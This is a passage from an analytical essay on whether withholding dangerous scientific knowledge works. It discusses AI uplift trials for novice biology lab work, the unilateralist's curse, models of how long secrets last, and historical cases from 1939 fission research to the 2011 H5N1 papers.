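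Those students have teachers, a legal laboratory and a task chosen because students can do it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is about whole programmes, in which many steps have to work together and the last ones have no instructions. Both accounts could be right, because beginners might learn each separate skill fairly quickly and still get stuck when they tried to combine them.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. Explosives are much easier to make than pathogens, as Aum's record also suggests, but the case shows that a determined person can teach himself more practical chemistry than one might expect.

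The barriers of material and manual skill hardly apply to attacks carried out entirely by computer. Someone who has a working program for breaking into a system needs no laboratory, and the program contains most of the skill. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. It is less clear that a digital attack could kill on the scale of a pandemic. To do so, an attacker would have to cause physical damage through the systems that run power, water or hospitals, and would need to know how those systems behave.

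A high rate of failure is also less comforting when a single success would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If each of 14 independent groups has a 5 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51 percent. If better information raises each group's chance to 7 percent, that figure rises to 64 percent. Nearly all the groups would still fail, so an observer might well conclude that the information had made no difference.

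### Trials of AI help

AI models could weaken the skill barrier by answering a beginner's questions as they arise. By early 2025, they appeared able to do this on written tests. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial, run in the summer of 2025, of whether this helps people at a laboratory bench. The organizers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The organizers assigned 76 of them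 to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Nobody showed either group how to do the tasks.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 percent), as did five in the internet group (6.6 percent), so AI made no detectable difference. The AI group did better at growing human cells, where 69 percent succeeded against 55 percent, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It also got further on average, with a higher share of people completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI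 model.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial was easier than reality in some ways, since the organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, separated the tasks and simplified some of them, but it was harder in that participants could not study outside the sessions. The models tested are now well over a year old.

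A later analysis suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge explains fewer of the failures than it first appeared to. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. The original coding suggested that 56 people had chosen the right components but only 12 of them had succeeded, which made hands-on work look like the bottleneck. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had ordered the right components along with wrong ones and then used the wrong ones. All 12 successes came from the 29 people who had both the right components and the right method in their last attempt, a success rate of 41 percent.

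The AI models had often given bad advice on this step, which required no manual skill, so many of these beginners failed because they lacked correct information. The 41 percent figure may overstate their practical ability, because people who chose correctly were probably more capable in general. Even so, the finding is better evidence for premise 1 than the trial's headline result. It also makes the headline result a poor guide to the present, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

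No laboratory trial of similar size seems to have tested these newer models. Recent evidence comes mainly from tasks done on a computer, where the effect of AI is much larger. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices attempted eight sets of biology problems, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than beginners, because they can ask better questions and recognize a wrong answer. They also already have more of what is needed besides knowledge. In a test from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote much better protocols with the model than without it, though none of the protocols was fully workable.

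Anthropic's judgements about its models suggest the same. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, from September 2026, treated that model as having reached the lower of the company's two thresholds for biological and chemical risk, which concerns help with weapons of known types. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Treating a model as having reached a threshold is a precaution and doesn't show that a real attacker would succeed, but it does suggest that people who know the models well no longer assume that practical obstacles will make the models' knowledge harmless.

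In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. These are opinions, and the same forecasters had expected far more people to finish the original trial than did. But one would expect roughly this pattern, with risk rising less than novices' success, if attackers are held back by a lack of skill and information and also face other obstacles.

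### Accidents by capable people

Most of the barriers that stop malevolent people don't stop well-meaning ones. A research institute has trained staff, money, equipment and a legal supply of samples, and it can cause a disaster by accident if its safeguards are poor.

This may have happened in 1977, when a strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It mostly struck people under about 25, because older people had met similar viruses before H1N1 disappeared in 1957. The strain was genetically almost identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses change quickly as they pass from person to person, so this one had very probably been stored in a freezer since then.

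How the H1N1 influenza virus returned in 1977 is still disputed. In *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015), Michelle Rozo and Gigi Kwik Gronvall consider a laboratory accident, an escape from a live-vaccine trial, and a deliberate release. They think a natural origin is unlikely but say the question can't be settled without more evidence. Chinese scientists said at the time that the laboratories under suspicion had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for years, but outsiders could not check this. In *Influenza: old and new threats* (2004), the virologist Peter Palese relayed a colleague's account that the virus came from vaccine trials on several thousand military recruits, but conceded that there was no hard evidence.

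The answer matters for the debate about risky influenza research, whose opponents have used 1977 as an example of a laboratory leak. It matters less for premise 2, because a laboratory escape and a badly run vaccine trial would both be cases of professionals starting a pandemic by mistake. The pandemic was mild, partly because so many people were already immune, and fell far short of a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. The pandemic is also consistent with Montague's claim about accidents, since the virus was old.

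Secrecy would not have helped in 1977, because knowledge of how to grow influenza was decades old and every virologist had it. Better safeguards or fewer stocks of the virus might have helped. Secrecy might help with a new and risky line of research, because many laboratories could take it up at once and the idea or the method may be the only thing they lack. Premise 1 can therefore hold more firmly for accidents than for attacks.

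### Knowledge that is really missing

The premise that lack of knowledge holds people back is strongest for knowledge in a form that does the work for the user. A finished program for attacking computers is the clearest case, since people who could never have written it can still run it. An AI model that corrects a beginner's particular mistakes comes close, because it gives the guidance that a textbook leaves out and a supervisor would normally provide.

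It also holds for a discovery that provides the one thing many people still lack. For Esvelt's 30,000 virus assemblers, that would be the identity of a virus likely to cause a pandemic. If Montague is right that an attacker could hardly identify such a virus alone, that difficulty is a reason to restrict the information.

The premise that lack of knowledge holds people back is weaker for nuclear weapon design, but still true. A capable state can work out a basic design in a few years, so prevention depends mainly on guarding the material. Secrecy still holds back groups that have no physicists as able as those Livermore chose. The premise fails for general science that students learn everywhere, and for methods so demanding that anyone able to carry them out could also have devised them.

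## Whether dangerous knowledge will come out anyway

Even where ignorance is what stops people, restriction helps only as long as they stay ignorant. Critics of premise 3 doubt that this will be long. Their objection has three steps:

1. If a discovery is possible, somebody will eventually make it.
2. If many people know a secret, one of them will eventually reveal it.
3. Once a secret is out, nobody can take it back.

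If all three are right, every restriction eventually fails. But premise 3 is only that restriction delays people's access to the knowledge, so critics also have to show that the delay is too short to be useful.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom illustrates all three steps with his "easy nukes" thought experiment, which starts from a real event. In September 1933 Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had also realized that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

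Szilard would want to keep this secret, but other physicists are bound to have the same idea. He could ask those most likely to think of it not to publish, but he will persuade few of them without explaining the danger, and explaining it spreads the knowledge he is trying to contain.

In the story, Szilard wins Einstein's support and the US government bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, without being able to say why. Physicists who have lost their jobs speculate about the reason, and some work it out and share it to impress colleagues. An opponent of the ban may publish the secret to show that the ban is useless. Meanwhile, government employees let information slip, spies carry it abroad, and foreign scientists discover the secret for themselves. Bostrom expects all this to happen "probably sooner" rather than later. Even if the bombs then destroyed civilization, the survivors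 would remember how they worked, and their descendants could build them again once they had glass and electricity.

Bostrom argues that censorship is at best a stopgap, which is hard to dispute in this case, but he chose an extreme case. The whole secret fits in a sentence, a bright student could work it out, and using it takes no special materials or skill. Censorship might keep knowledge secret for much longer if finding it takes years of specialized research.

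### Whether people will make every possible discovery

The most general form of the first step is the technology completion conjecture, from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds, roughly, that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Bostrom argues that general progress makes neglected discoveries easier, until even a tiny effort is enough. Suppressing one paper on a dangerous method does not stop the progress in neighbouring fields that will one day make the method obvious.

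Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to develop, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, adds that the conjecture can't be strictly true, because no civilization has the time and resources to build every possible machine. He finds this objection uninteresting, though, since the danger comes from what people could build if they wanted to.

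People who think discoveries are inevitable point to how often people make the same one independently. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, note that an American and a Frenchman found the same process for making aluminium in 1886, and that lawyers for two inventors filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They conclude that attempts to block a technology "only delay the inevitable". Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all human work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Kelly (2010) cites a larger collection by the psychologist Dean Simonton, who found 1,546 cases by combining several lists of parallel inventions.

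A list of parallel inventions can't show how common parallel invention is, because it leaves out everything that only one person invented. Also, many inventors were looking for a telephone or cheap aluminium, whereas few people are looking for a way to cause a pandemic. But a scientist studying how diseases spread may still come across one.

Drago's *Technocalvinism* replies to Barnett and his co-authors with examples of inventions that people ignored or lost. Mesoamerican societies put wheels on toys but not on carts. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical astronomical computer in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Builders lost the secret of Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Drago adds that the claim that technologies are inevitable is impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a missing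 technology needs more time or wasn't important.

All of Drago's examples eventually arrived or returned, so they are better evidence for long delays than for permanent ones. Delays of centuries would be more than enough for premise 3, but those delays happened when there were few scientists and communication was slow, and today's are probably much shorter.

Sandberg's survey of attempts to ban or control technologies gives some idea of when delay is feasible. He finds that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body sets and enforces the rules. They tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives are strong, or when many parties are involved. For example, the international ban on blinding laser weapons has largely held, but American export controls in the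 1990s failed to contain strong encryption. Sandberg concludes that "None of the bans have been watertight" and expects somebody to develop cheap, deadly technologies sooner or later.

Dangerous biology has features of both groups. The work is increasingly cheap and easy to hide, but hardly anyone wants the catastrophe it could cause. Sandberg also observes that bans affect research more than use, because researchers usually work in the open, need funding and try to obey the law. A ban can therefore delay discoveries that terrorists would use, even if the terrorists would ignore the ban.

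### The unilateralist's curse

The second step of the objection doesn't require anyone who knows a secret to be malevolent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which everyone wants what is best for the world and any member can act alone. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think the discovery is too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

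If N people know a secret and each independently has a chance p of publishing it, the chance that somebody does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 5 percent, this comes to 64 percent for 20 people and over 99 percent for 100. The same calculation applies to journals. Bostrom points out that an author rejected by one journal can try another, so if 20 journals each have a 5 percent chance of accepting a dangerous paper, an author who keeps trying has a 64 percent chance of publishing it.

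Bostrom and colleagues derive p from errors of judgement. Each person estimates the value of publishing and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates scatter around the true value, and whether anyone publishes depends on the most favourable one, however sensible the average is. If publication would do harm equal to one standard deviation of these errors, each person has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that somebody publishes is then 50 percent with four people and 58 percent with five.

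The formula overstates the danger when people make the same mistakes. Colleagues share training and evidence, so their judgements are not independent. If all 20 always reached the same conclusion, the chance of publication would be 5 percent instead of 64, and real groups fall somewhere between those figures.

People who understand the problem can also correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such people share their reasoning, demand stronger evidence before acting alone, or accept a group decision. In the example with 20 people, a majority would favour publication less than once in a billion times. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against the view that the curse afflicts all agents regardless of how they reason. But none of these remedies restrains a person who ignores them, and a large group is likely to include such a person.

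The unilateralist might also be right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends independent action, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents have been responsible for much progress. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that nobody should. Successes of this kind may be easier to remember than failures. Ellsberg also revealed what a government had done, which is a much better reason for defying the majority than wanting to publish a method of mass killing.

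The formula also helps with Szilard's dilemma. If he tells 20 colleagues and each has a 5 percent chance of revealing the secret, it comes out 64 percent of the time. If he says nothing and each has a 10 percent chance of discovering the secret and innocently publishing it, it comes out 88 percent of the time, so he should tell them. If that chance is only 2 percent, it comes out 33 percent of the time, and he should keep quiet. He should tell them only if each is more likely to discover and publish the secret independently than to reveal it after being told.

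### How long secrets last

The chance that a secret has leaked also grows with time. If each of N people has a chance p of revealing it in any one year, the chance that it stays secret for t years is (1 − p)^(Nt). Sotos used the same formula for the survival of civilizations.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from three exposed scandals:

- the US National Security Agency's PRISM programme of internet surveillance, which he took to involve 30,000 people for six years
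- the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated, with 6,700 people for 25 years
- faulty forensic work at the FBI, with 500 people for six years

He assumed each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. That gave leak rates per person per year from about 4 in a million for PRISM to 245 in a million for the FBI.

The table shows how many people can share a secret while keeping the chance of a leak below 5 percent. The middle column gives Grimes's own results for his lowest rate, and the right-hand column applies the same calculation to his highest.

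| Years the secret must last | Most people who can know, lowest leak rate | Most people who can know, highest leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2,531 | 42 |
| 10 | 1,257 | 21 |
| 20 | 628 | 10 |
| 50 | 251 | 4 |
| 100 | 125 | 2 |

The prospects are much better if an even chance of a leak is acceptable. A secret that 100 people know would take about 1,700 years to reach that chance at the lowest leak rate and 28 years at the highest.

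Grimes wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could not have stayed hidden. His paper attracted a lot of criticism, some of it about the mathematics. He published a *Correction* (2016) to his equations for groups whose size changes over time, which did not affect the results for groups of constant size. The input values are a bigger problem, and a commenter in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) called them "completely unsupportable".

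Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out, which makes leaks seem more common than they are. If only one in ten secrets of PRISM's size and age had come out, the leak rate would be six to seven times lower than Grimes estimated. Bostrom similarly argues that scientific self-censorship looks ineffective from the known cases, but that a truly successful attempt might leave no public trace.

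Hagen also objects that Grimes counted whole organizations as if everyone in them knew the secret. This error works in the other direction, making the estimated leak rate too low. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the rate would be 100 times his estimate. Grimes overcounted deliberately, to be generous to the conspirators, but nobody knows which of the two errors is larger. The Tuskegee study was hardly a secret, since the researchers published about it in medical journals.

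The three cases also differ from dangerous knowledge in that they were scandals, exposed by people who thought they were stopping a wrong. Someone who knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous has less reason to tell the public, but foreign spies have more reason to seek that person out. A leak may also reveal that a secret project exists without revealing how the technique works. We therefore can't use Grimes's rates to estimate how long a particular technical secret will last.

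A critic in Little Atoms asked why the chance of a leak should stay the same from year to year, since some secrets matter less as they age. People also change their minds about keeping secrets. Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible and at first resolved to tell nobody, but he confided in colleagues once war broke out.

If people leak independently and at a steady rate, halving the number who know a secret doubles the time it is likely to last, whatever the rate. This favours arrangements such as the secure facilities that Bloomfield and colleagues propose, where researchers never see the data. Hagen notes that organizations can also divide a secret so that few members know all of it. He adds, following the philosopher David Coady, that a secret need not last forever to serve its purpose. Some restrictions likewise need to last only until a defence is ready.

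The third step of the objection, that nobody can take a secret back, is nearly true of anything that fits in a computer file, but practical skill can die out when people stop using it. The permanence of publication is also a reason for caution, because publishing a result by mistake, unlike withholding one, can't be undone.

### "If I don't, somebody else will"

Scientists sometimes justify their work by arguing that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. Bostrom answers that a researcher has at least some effect on when the discovery happens. If a researcher's efforts made no difference to the date, they would be a waste of time and money, and the researcher should stop for that reason.

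How much one team can delay a discovery by stopping depends on how many others are working on it. Suppose ten teams are looking for something, and each finds it at a rate of 5 percent a year. The average wait is then two years. If one team stops, the wait grows by between two and three months, and if five stop, it doubles to four years. Each team can truthfully say that stopping would make little difference, even though the discovery comes early because they all continue.

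Bostrom argues that even a one-month delay could be important if the technology would pose a significant risk every month until defences are ready. In the earlier example, with a hazard rate of 1 percent a year, a protection rate of 2 percent and work on protection continuing during the delay, a one-month delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by only about 0.06 percentage points. But if the catastrophe would kill 1.2 billion people, that saves more than 600,000 lives on average.

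Salary and reputation explain why scientists do the work even if it changes nothing else, but they don't justify the risk to everyone else. A better defense is that a careful team should make the discovery before a careless one. Bostrom's answer doesn't rule this out, because this defense concerns who makes the discovery and what they do with it. But it is a reason to do the research without publishing the result, because publishing gives it to the careless team as well.

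By the same figures, secrecy is hardly worth the effort when outsiders are likely to make the discovery soon. Suppose 100 people know a secret and leak at Grimes's highest rate, while ten outside teams have a combined discovery rate of 50 percent a year. The chance of a leak is only about 2.4 percent a year. Cutting the number of people who know to ten would barely make the secret last longer, because somebody else would probably find it within about two years. Restriction can last much longer if nobody else is looking, or if outsiders don't know there is anything to find.

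### Whether AI makes rediscovery faster

No one seems to have directly measured how much AI shortens the time to independent rediscovery, so any estimate is an inference. The simplest is to treat AI as adding researchers. If it gave each of the ten teams ten times its present research capacity and discovery sped up in proportion, the average wait would fall from two years to about ten weeks.

Discovery won't always speed up in proportion. AI probably speeds it up most where a computer can both produce and test an idea, as with software flaws. It probably helps less where someone has to run slow experiments, and least with learning how a new pathogen would spread in the outside world, if Montague is right that no laboratory can show this.

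AI could also change who can rediscover something. Lewis and colleagues argue for hiding even easy discoveries from unsophisticated attackers, but their case is weaker if those attackers can use a model to work the discoveries out. Redaction in particular would be less effective, because an attacker who reads a paper that announces a result but omits the method knows exactly what to ask the model for.

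A shorter delay isn't necessarily less useful, though. If AI made both rediscovery and work on defences ten times as fast, a restriction would last a tenth as long, but defenders would get as much done before it failed. The delay loses value if AI speeds up finding dangerous methods more than it speeds up building and distributing defences. That could easily happen with pandemics, because a model may find a method in days, while factories still need months to produce enough vaccine.

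## What past attempts to withhold knowledge achieved

Scientists and governments have often tried to withhold dangerous knowledge. In the cases that are now public, it stayed hidden for between a few weeks and 28 years. People's use of that time also varied widely, and often they did nothing with it.

### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Leo Szilard began trying to keep nuclear chain reactions secret before anyone knew how to produce one. According to Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, he patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he was then considering, and suspected that he wanted to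 make money from the patent.

The matter became urgent in January 1939, when Szilard learned that uranium nuclei can split. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits. By mid-March, Szilard, Enrico Fermi and their colleagues at Columbia University had measured about two neutrons per split. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publication. Fermi had answered Szilard's first appeal for secrecy with "Nuts!" but went along with the majority.

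Szilard and his friends then proposed a sensible plan to other laboratories. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would hold them back and the laboratories would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr and a group in Washington. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, and on 22 April it published an estimate that each split nucleus released three to four neutrons.

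Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, but his team also had practical reasons to publish. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and they doubted that everyone would keep to it. If others published first, the French might lose the funding they needed to develop nuclear power. An American press release had already wrongly credited their main discovery to the Washington group. Weart thinks they might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written to them.

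The French estimate almost immediately led the physicist George Thomson to warn the British government and three German scientists to write to ministries in Berlin. Britain and Germany then started official research programmes. One dissenting team had been enough to defeat the plan, which is consistent with the unilateralist's curse.

Restriction worked much better in 1940, when the war had changed many physicists' minds. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked Fermi to keep secret a measurement suggesting that carbon would work in a reactor. Louis Turner at Princeton delayed a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element suitable for bombs, later called plutonium. But in June the *Physical Review* printed a Berkeley paper reporting the first step towards that element, because its authors had not noticed the connection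 with fission.

After protests about the Berkeley paper, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee that he chaired. Within a few weeks, the committee had stopped the publication of anything sensitive in the United States, without help from the government. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and public thanks to the authors, who therefore had less to lose by waiting. The physicist Abraham Pais later called this silence "the most important nonevent in the history of the Physical Review", as karvind recalls in *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, a post on Slashdot.

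### Whether the silence misled Germany

Weart suggests that publishing the carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons for a reactor, so they turned to heavy water and never got enough of it. A published American figure might have exposed their mistake. *Piles of piles* (2020) gives the usual version of this story, in which a mistake by the physicist Walther Bothe left Germany dependent on heavy water from Norway, and Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted the supply.

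Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject most of this story. They repeated Bothe's analysis with modern data and found that he had overestimated the absorption by about 20 percent, largely because he relied on a wrong value that Fermi also used. But Bothe was right that German graphite was unsuitable, because it contained more boron, a strong neutron absorber, than any graphite Fermi considered. The Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania. Germany had no comparable coke and was short of coke even for making steel.

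The American figure would not have been new to the Germans, because Fermi's 1940 measurement matched what Werner Heisenberg had calculated in 1939. Park and colleagues think Fermi got his figure partly by mistake. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, reported boron in Bothe's graphite within months, but the German army still decided in February 1942 that purer carbon was practically impossible to make.

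Secrecy may have made some difference. Bothe's experiment was 13 months before the army's decision, and a measurement from someone of Fermi's standing could have convinced him at once that pure carbon would work. Germany might then have looked harder for purer material. But it would still have needed the coke, and an army under pressure in Russia would have had to pay for the search. The carbon measurement is therefore much weaker evidence that secrecy worked than the usual story implies.

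Withholding nuclear research also drew attention to it. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Deletion can create this kind of attention hazard, but we can't tell how much it mattered here. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway explains that in October 1941 a spy had already sent Moscow a British report on the feasibility of a bomb. Stalin ordered research in September 1942, after news of German work.

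### The Soviet bomb

The United States first tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)* says that the project stayed secret from Germany and Japan, but that spies for the Soviet Union, then an American ally, got into Los Alamos and several other sites.

Spying probably saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building an atomic bomb. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission gave that estimate for Klaus Fuchs's help in a 1950 interview (reported in the newspaper article *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*). Bostrom, drawing on Holloway's research, gives the same figure for all Soviet espionage. Perfect secrecy would therefore have stretched the gap between the first American and Soviet bomb tests from four years to five or six.

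The Soviet Union learned some of what it knew from information the Americans made public. Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work, and within days the US government published an official account of the project, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. It described the two main routes to a bomb, though Time's *Science Striking Twelve* said that Soviet scientists could have told their government about those anyway. Physics Today's *A Tale of Openness and Secrecy* describes a 1946 textbook that ran into trouble before publication. Its writers insisted that any physicist could have worked out the contents from Smyth's report and recent journals.

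A shortage of uranium seems to have slowed the Soviet bomb project at least as much as a shortage of information. Gordin reports in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had secured 97 percent of the world's known uranium. In August 1945, Soviet leaders did not know where they would get uranium. By 1951 their project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them searching for uranium or mining it. Holloway says a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany saved the Soviet project a year on its first reactor, about as much time as spying may have saved overall.

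The American government did little with its four-year monopoly on the bomb. Holloway says Washington and Moscow did not discuss the bomb between Hiroshima and June 1946, except to arrange talks at the United Nations. Those talks produced no international control. The government also greatly overestimated how long the monopoly would last. Groves told the Senate in 1945 that a secret Soviet effort would probably take 15 to 20 years, and in September 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

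According to Gordin, people with more access to secret information tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew about the uranium shortage and the state of Soviet industry, but he did not allow for how much Stalin would make the country sacrifice. From 1945 to 1949, others kept predicting that a Soviet bomb was "five years" away. These errors matter because a government that expects a secret to last twenty years has little reason to act quickly.

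### Secret patents

Wartime patents provide the best statistical evidence that restriction can work. In July 1940 Congress let the US patent office order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. Violators later faced up to two years in prison. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, counts about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications filed during the war, on subjects including radar, codes and synthetic materials. The government cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 were still in force at the end of the year, mostly for nuclear inventions.

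To test whether the secrecy orders worked, Gross identified 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the title of a patent filed between 1940 and 1945, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. He then measured how often other patents and books used them each year. Before 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from other new patents. Their use then jumped and stayed higher for at least a decade. In books, Gross found no such jump for words from patents that officials had reviewed but left open.

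This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of public view for up to five years. It doesn't show that foreign spies never obtained them, because spies wouldn't have published what they learned. It also doesn't separate the effect of the patent orders from that of ordinary military secrecy, which covered much of the same research. Gross left out the atomic bomb project's patents, so the result doesn't simply reflect that project's exceptional secrecy.

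The orders had some unusual advantages. One office saw every application, inventors faced prison if they talked, and the restriction had a natural end. Gross also found that the restriction held back later inventions, one of the harms to weigh against the time gained.

### Cryptography

The British intelligence agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret without a leak. For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this was unnecessary in principle, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. As far as anyone knows, GCHQ made little use of the discovery.

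Researchers outside the agency soon made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, with a method much like Williamson's, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised the equivalent of Cocks's in 1977. The secrecy therefore delayed public knowledge by two to seven years, depending on which discovery one counts from. GCHQ's staff kept the earlier work secret for 27 years, until the agency revealed it in 1997. Their discretion made no difference to the public discovery, because Diffie and Hellman worked without a leak or even a hint that the problem had a solution.

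The US government tried to stop strong encryption from spreading. Bostrom says its attempts to block publication and use failed, and Sandberg says export controls failed because code was easy to copy and trade over the internet was growing. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that quickly spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters printed the program's code as a book, which they could legally export, and people overseas scanned it into computers. The government relaxed most of the controls in 2000.

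For years, U.S. export controls led American companies to sell weakened encryption abroad. Companies that feared prosecution obeyed, but hobbyists found ways around the rules. The controls therefore probably did more to delay ordinary people's use of strong encryption than to keep it from determined criminals or foreign governments.

### The hydrogen bomb and *The Progressive*

In March 1979 a federal judge stopped an American magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The article's author, Howard Morland, had no access to classified documents and wrote it from public sources and interviews. The government argued that this made no difference, because the law treats such information as secret no matter who produces it. Morland wanted to show that secrecy shielded the nuclear establishment from criticism and allowed it to "conduct business as usual",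 in words that Bostrom quotes.

The ban lasted about six months. It prompted other amateurs to work out the secret, and in September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from one of them, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. The court order probably brought the article far more readers.

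However, the secret had stayed out of public view for 28 years after the design was invented in 1951. During that time the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France all built hydrogen bombs. Secrecy therefore lasted much longer against people who weren't seriously looking than against governments that were. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the article to build a bomb. But this doesn't show that publishing was safe in general, because a hydrogen bomb also needs material and industry that only a few states have.

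### Influenza, botulinum and mirror bacteria

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, a board that advises the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the work. The board wanted legitimate researchers to receive those details, but officials could not find a practical way to share them. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, and the board changed its mind in March 2012. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

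The restriction therefore delayed the papers by about six months. Influenza researchers also voluntarily paused similar experiments for a year. The US government used some of this time to write rules for reviewing risky research before it starts. Early review is sensible because by the time a paper reaches a journal, reviewers, colleagues and conference audiences may already know the result. Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011.

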